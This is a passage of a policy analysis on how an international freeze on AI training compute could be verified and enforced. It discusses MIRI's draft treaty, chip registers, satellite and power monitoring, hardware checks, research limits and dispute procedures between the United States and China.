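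Many disputes would also be too small for that. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has detailed arrangements for monitoring how each country uses its compute and for destroying that compute, but almost none for the two governments to decide together which uses to allow. Iran and the Europeans spent most of 2004 arguing about what a suspension of enrichment covered. The United States and China would have similar arguments about training runs, and the response window would keep shrinking in the meantime.

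## How a freeze on AI compute could be checked and kept up

In Gan's model, governments can buy as much monitoring as they are willing to pay for. In practice, inspectors would have to find out where AI chips are, what the declared chips are computing, and whether anyone is hiding more. They could start counting chips soon, but they have no proven way to tell what a chip is computing without intrusive access, and no instrument can rule out hidden data centres.

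*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has the most detailed rules for such a freeze. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that wants a long halt because it fears superintelligence would cause human extinction.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. It bans any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP, which is slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in 2025. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. MIRI's researchers would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

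The draft counts chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be at a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the banned amount of training. The United States and China would form a council to govern the agreement, and each would have a veto. A technical body would coordinate inspections.

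### Counting the chips

Under the draft, each government registers its clusters within 120 days and updates the register every 90 days. Owners give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. New chips are fairly easy to track from the factory because few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them.

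Governments could begin accounting for AI chips now, using sales records. The main gap is the chips that have already left the recorded supply chain. MIRI's researchers think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

The register also depends on what counts as an AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics chips could also be used to violate an agreement. The most powerful consumer chips are nearly as capable as specialised ones, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues.

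Inspectors can check a register with existing methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. A chip could also report its location by measuring how quickly it exchanges signals with servers in known places. But current chips do not protect the secret key behind such reports well enough to keep it from a determined government.

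Officials who enforce export controls face the same problem on a smaller scale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists some fairly established checks, such as inspecting a data centre by video and comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business. It also proposes a new one, in which officials ask the buyer at short notice to return particular chips. A buyer who has passed those chips on can't produce them. This check resembles Patton and Podvig's random draws of missile silos.

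If one chip in ten has left the building and officials ask to see twenty at random, they have an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only one in a hundred has gone, the chance falls to 18 per cent. The method would probably catch a buyer who resells in bulk, but could easily miss one who sells only a few chips.

### What satellites and power lines show

Satellites can see a large data centre's cooling equipment, electrical substation and strong heat signature. Intelligence agencies already watch for these signs and can compare the images with electricity data. The method works less well for smaller clusters. The table uses MIRI's estimates, except for the power figures, which are multiples of the 700 watts that one H100 draws.

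| Size of cluster, in H100s | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP | What would help foreigners find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Satellites, power data, sales records |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Satellites, power data, sales records |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Sales records and inspections; satellites are unreliable |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | Sales records, inspections, informants, watching the black market |
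| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Much the same, but inspections are less reliable |

Small clusters are hard to detect by their power use, since sixteen chips use only about as much as a home charger for an electric car. The MIRI draft therefore starts with the largest sites. Governments would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, and would take two years to cover the rest. Most chips are in a few big facilities, so this schedule would cover most of them quickly.

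A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed MIRI's cap on training compute in less than two weeks, perhaps without being detected by satellite. Such a breach would not necessarily be dangerous, because MIRI set the cap below the level at which it expected models to be dangerous. Overtaking the best existing models would take far more compute. Small clusters become a serious problem only as training becomes more efficient.

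### What the declared chips are doing

The operator of a declared data centre could keep a record of every job its chips run. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs to check the record, and the operator would then show that too little unexplained chip time remained for a forbidden training run.

To rule out a single forbidden run at a site with 10,000 H100s, inspectors would have to account for almost 99 per cent of the site's chip time. At MIRI's rates, $10^{24}$ FLOP takes one H100 about 11,700 days, which is only 1.3 per cent of the 900,000 chip-days available at the site between two updates of the register. At a site with 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to account for almost 99.9 per cent. Repeating the jobs also requires a computing facility that both governments trust not to leak, and they do not have one.

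Limiting the connections between chips would make leftover time less useful for training. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a finished model answering questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to read any code.

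However, such groups would be too big for MIRI's cap, since 128 H100s could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP on their own in about three months. The limit would also weaken if researchers found ways to train with less communication, which is partly why MIRI's draft restricts research on such methods.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all data that enters or leaves a cluster, so that inspectors can later check the operator's account against it. Others would still have to interpret this evidence. Power readings are simpler to collect, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that such readings could distinguish training from other work if a government wanted to mislead inspectors. The readings would be better for showing whether a data centre was switched off.

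Checks built into the hardware could be more precise. Some leading AI chips already support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Harack and colleagues think adding new functions to AI chips would take years, and that it might be impossible to prove a finished chip had no hidden functions. They prefer separate devices, for instance in the network equipment. Engineers might design and build these within months, using older manufacturing methods that both countries could inspect.

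The two groups give different answers about what is possible now. MIRI's researchers believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today, but would be after five years of serious effort. (Aaron Scher of MIRI contributed to both studies, so even where they agree, they are not fully independent.)

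The difference is mostly in what governments would accept. MIRI's proposal would station inspectors at data centres and switch off any chips they could not monitor adequately. That could work with present technology, but governments might have to leave very expensive data centres idle until better monitoring equipment was available.

### Chips that nobody has declared

None of the methods for watching declared chips works on a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls such sites the most difficult challenge and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the best way to find them.

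A secret project needs builders, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might reveal it. Governments already have ways to encourage informants. The US securities regulator pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft would protect informants from retaliation, cancel contracts that forbid them to speak and offer asylum to their families.

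Whistleblowing works only if someone knows about the violation and dares to reveal it. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but the West had no proof of it until one of the programme's directors defected. A secret AI project might need far fewer people, especially once AI systems can do most of the research.

Intelligence agencies can look for unusual hiring, chip rentals and purchases. But they often can't publish what they find, as with the alleged Chinese nuclear test. An inspection of the suspected site could settle such a case.

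MIRI's draft allows up to twenty challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the council must approve each one by consensus, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Soviet Union had similar protection under the Biological Weapons Convention, because complaints went to the Security Council, where it had a veto. An AI agreement would need an inspection right at least as strong as the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection that the other side has no right to refuse, although no member has ever used it.

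### Why internal use is harder to check than training

Training requires chips to exchange data constantly, and inspectors can look for this traffic without knowing what the model is for. Running a finished model takes relatively few chips, and the work looks much the same whether a customer is asking for a recipe or an engineer is asking for a better training algorithm.

To check a freeze on internal deployment, inspectors would have to know who was using the model and read or automatically classify their requests. Many companies already scan for forbidden uses, such as help with biological weapons. Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy, but proving to a foreign government that the scanning covered everything would be much harder. The classifiers can also make mistakes, and they can't detect use on unmonitored chips.

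The MIRI draft tries to avoid the problem by halting training before models can do much AI research themselves. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers thought existing models were probably not yet capable enough to matter. That view is harder to defend since METR found in 2026 that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research. A freeze that began now would have to cover some uses of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

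### Limits on research

If a freeze covered only training, researchers could still find ways to get more from the same amount of computing. MIRI's draft therefore bans or controls research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips, while allowing work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

Such limits are harder to check because researchers can develop a new idea with so little equipment. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power than eight H100s provide. That is half the size of the clusters MIRI would leave unmonitored. But researchers need more chips to test whether an idea still works at a larger scale, and many don't, so a secret project becomes easier to detect as it gets closer to being useful.

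Scher lists 28 measures that might help, though some only discourage research rather than detect it. At known AI companies, software could search the code for new training methods, and resident auditors could watch the work. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The authorities could also interview people with the right skills, who probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology, but most checks on how chips are used still do.

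One of the more promising measures against secret algorithm research is to block the use of its results. Inspectors would examine the code for every substantial training run on the monitored chips and reject any unfamiliar method. A secret team could still invent a better algorithm but would have trouble using it on those chips, which hold most of the world's computing power. The technical body could also test new models, because an unexplained improvement would show that research was continuing somewhere, though not who was doing it.

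Scher deliberately leaves aside which research to forbid, but he warns that a government could use monitoring of scientists to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. A short freeze might do better without limits on research, but they become hard to avoid if the freeze is to last for many years.

### Inspection and secrecy

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors must see enough to be sure that a country is complying, but not so much that its rival gains a military advantage from what they learn. For some weapons, no level of access meets both conditions, so the two countries keep arming. Gan left this argument out of his model.

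AI data centres could easily be such a case. The code and data that prove what a company is training are also its most valuable secrets, and some data centres do military or intelligence work. The simplest safeguards are procedural. MIRI's draft bars inspectors from taking data away and lets sensitive sites use more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign visitors.

Harack and colleagues propose a more ambitious technical answer:

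1. Equipment at the data centre produces a short code for each piece of data in a job. This code, called a cryptographic commitment, does not reveal the data but would no longer match if anyone changed them.
2. The operator sends the real data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
3. A program that both governments have reviewed checks the data against the code and tests whether the job broke the rules.
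4. The governments see only the result.

In theory, this removes the conflict, because a country could prove it had complied without showing anyone its work. But the neutral data centre would hold some of the world's most valuable secrets and would have to withstand both countries' best hackers. Although parts of the system already exist, nobody has shown that the whole can work securely on this scale.

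Encryption also can't hide where a data centre is. With a register of every large cluster, a rival would know exactly what to bomb. MIRI counts this as an advantage, because the threat of losing its chips might deter a country from breaking out of the freeze. A general responsible for defending the data centres would probably see it as the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. Harack and colleagues propose research on data centres in containers, which a military might be able to move to undisclosed locations while inspectors continued to monitor them.

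### What happens to a fixed cap

MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If this continued, models would keep improving under a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP, even if everyone obeyed it. After two years, developers could train a model as capable as the cap first allowed with one ninth of the computing. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, they would need only one thirty-sixth.

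| Years into the freeze | FLOP needed, at threefold a year | Time on 16 H100s | FLOP needed, at sixfold a year | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{24}$ | 2 years | $10^{24}$ | 2 years |
| 1 | $3.3\times10^{23}$ | 8 months | $1.7\times10^{23}$ | 4 months |
| 2 | $1.1\times10^{23}$ | 81 days | $2.8\times10^{22}$ | 20 days |
| 3 | $3.7\times10^{22}$ | 27 days | $4.6\times10^{21}$ | 3 days |

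At the faster rate, a developer in the third year could use less than $10^{22}$ FLOP to train a model as capable as the best the cap originally allowed, and would not have to report the run. A developer that used the full cap after two years would get as much from it as from $9\times10^{24}$ FLOP at the start, or $3.6\times10^{25}$ at the faster rate. DeepSeek-V3 took about $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, which would already have been above the cap.

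Lowering the cap would keep the limit on ability constant, but inspectors would have to watch smaller clusters. To preserve the original margin after two years, the sixteen-chip limit would have to fall below two chips at the slower rate and below half a chip at the faster one. MIRI accepts that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous and doubts that governments could or should monitor them.

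Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for the same performance sevenfold, which equals nearly two years of average progress. A cap lowered on a steady schedule would be too high after such a jump.

The alternative is to slow the research. Scher guesses that a legal ban might cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion to effort, one year's threefold gain would take ten years even at the upper figure. That assumption is optimistic, because AI systems could replace many of the researchers who stopped. Still, the calculation shows why a long freeze depends so heavily on research limits, although these are the hardest to check.

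### Keeping the rules up to date

MIRI's draft calls for a review conference every three years. Threefold annual progress would make the original cap 27 times too high by then, so the thresholds need to change sooner. The technical body can propose changes at any time, and it would test newly trained models to measure how much ability a given amount of computing now produces. In an emergency, its director can change a threshold immediately.

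However, an emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and each member has a veto. If the United States and China disagree, the older and looser cap returns. It would be safer for the cap to fall on an agreed schedule unless both governments voted to keep it where it was. The country that wanted a stricter limit would then not have to persuade the other every year.

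Safety research needs its own rules, because a freeze that stopped it would waste the time gained. The technical body could authorise safety evaluations and other work it considered harmless, even above the cap. Monitored runs could use only training techniques on an approved list. Inspectors could check code against a list more easily than they could judge a researcher's intentions, but new safety methods would also have to wait for approval. The wait should be short so that the best safety researchers don't spend the freeze on paperwork.

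Ambiguous findings are a greater threat to the agreement. Under the draft, an accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both periods start with the complaint, so adding 24 hours for site access brings the total to six days, even if the council decides instantly. This is fast by diplomatic standards, but the speed is necessary because a slow dispute uses up the response window.

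The council also needs consensus to find a violation, which is a serious flaw because China could block the finding if the United States accused it. The draft then lets the accuser act alone on "credible evidence", first with sanctions if there is time, and as a last resort with cyberattacks or military strikes. It asks the council to review such actions afterwards, but the council would be just as divided.

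A better rule could build on the draft, which requires owners to switch off chips that the technical body decides it can't adequately monitor. Governments could make the shutdown automatic after any unresolved finding, with no veto, so that a disputed data centre stayed off until inspectors were satisfied. An innocent country would lose some days of computing but would not have to admit guilt, and its accuser would not have to start racing again to feel safe. To discourage false complaints, the agreement could limit the number of complaints each side can make in a year.

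### Ending the freeze

The draft has no end date. MIRI suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have spent years solving AI safety problems, agree on which methods work, and can develop stronger models in a project open to worldwide monitoring. These aims are sensible, but two governments could disagree for a long time about whether researchers had met them. Since lifting the restrictions requires consensus, they would stay in place until the more cautious government agreed.

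The other government's only option would be to withdraw, which would require twelve months' notice. During that time, it would have to give up or disable all its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A country that wanted to leave in order to build better AI would be unlikely to agree to that. MIRI's researchers themselves observe that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed.

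Iran's experience suggests that a freeze with no end date can turn into a quarrel about who is stalling. If the date is fixed, though, both countries may spend the last months preparing to race. They could reduce both problems by agreeing on dates for deciding whether to raise the cap and on the tests a model must pass first. They would then raise the cap in small steps and keep the inspectors in place after each one. Each country should also have to announce new training before it begins, which OpenAI did not do when it ended its September halt.

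### Steps one country can take alone

A government can make a later freeze easier to check without first stopping any AI work. It could require companies to report large computing clusters and protect employees who reveal hidden ones. These steps require neither new technology nor a rival's consent, and the government would learn things about its own industry that it ought to know anyway. Its leader could also publicly order officials to report any secret AI project, even one that a superior had approved. In 1973 the director of the CIA gave a similar order about activities outside the agency's charter.

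Decisions about where to build are more urgent, because a data centre is hard to move later. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that foreigners could one day inspect the facilities without seeing the equipment. MIRI urges governments not to build secret data centres, since each one would give rivals a reason to doubt any later register of data centres.

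The United States could also use its export controls to practice verification. It already has a reason to find out where exported chips have gone, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that the same checks could later support an international agreement. However, the checks would first be tested on foreign buyers, and Beijing would not be reassured by an improvement in Washington's ability to inspect others.

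An American data centre would make a better demonstration. The government could limit the links between the centre's chips, put monitoring devices on its network and invite Chinese engineers to look for weaknesses. The engineers could learn whether the equipment worked before either government had to rely on it, although testing one site would prove nothing about the rest of the country. Finding a flaw would also be useful if the engineers reported it.
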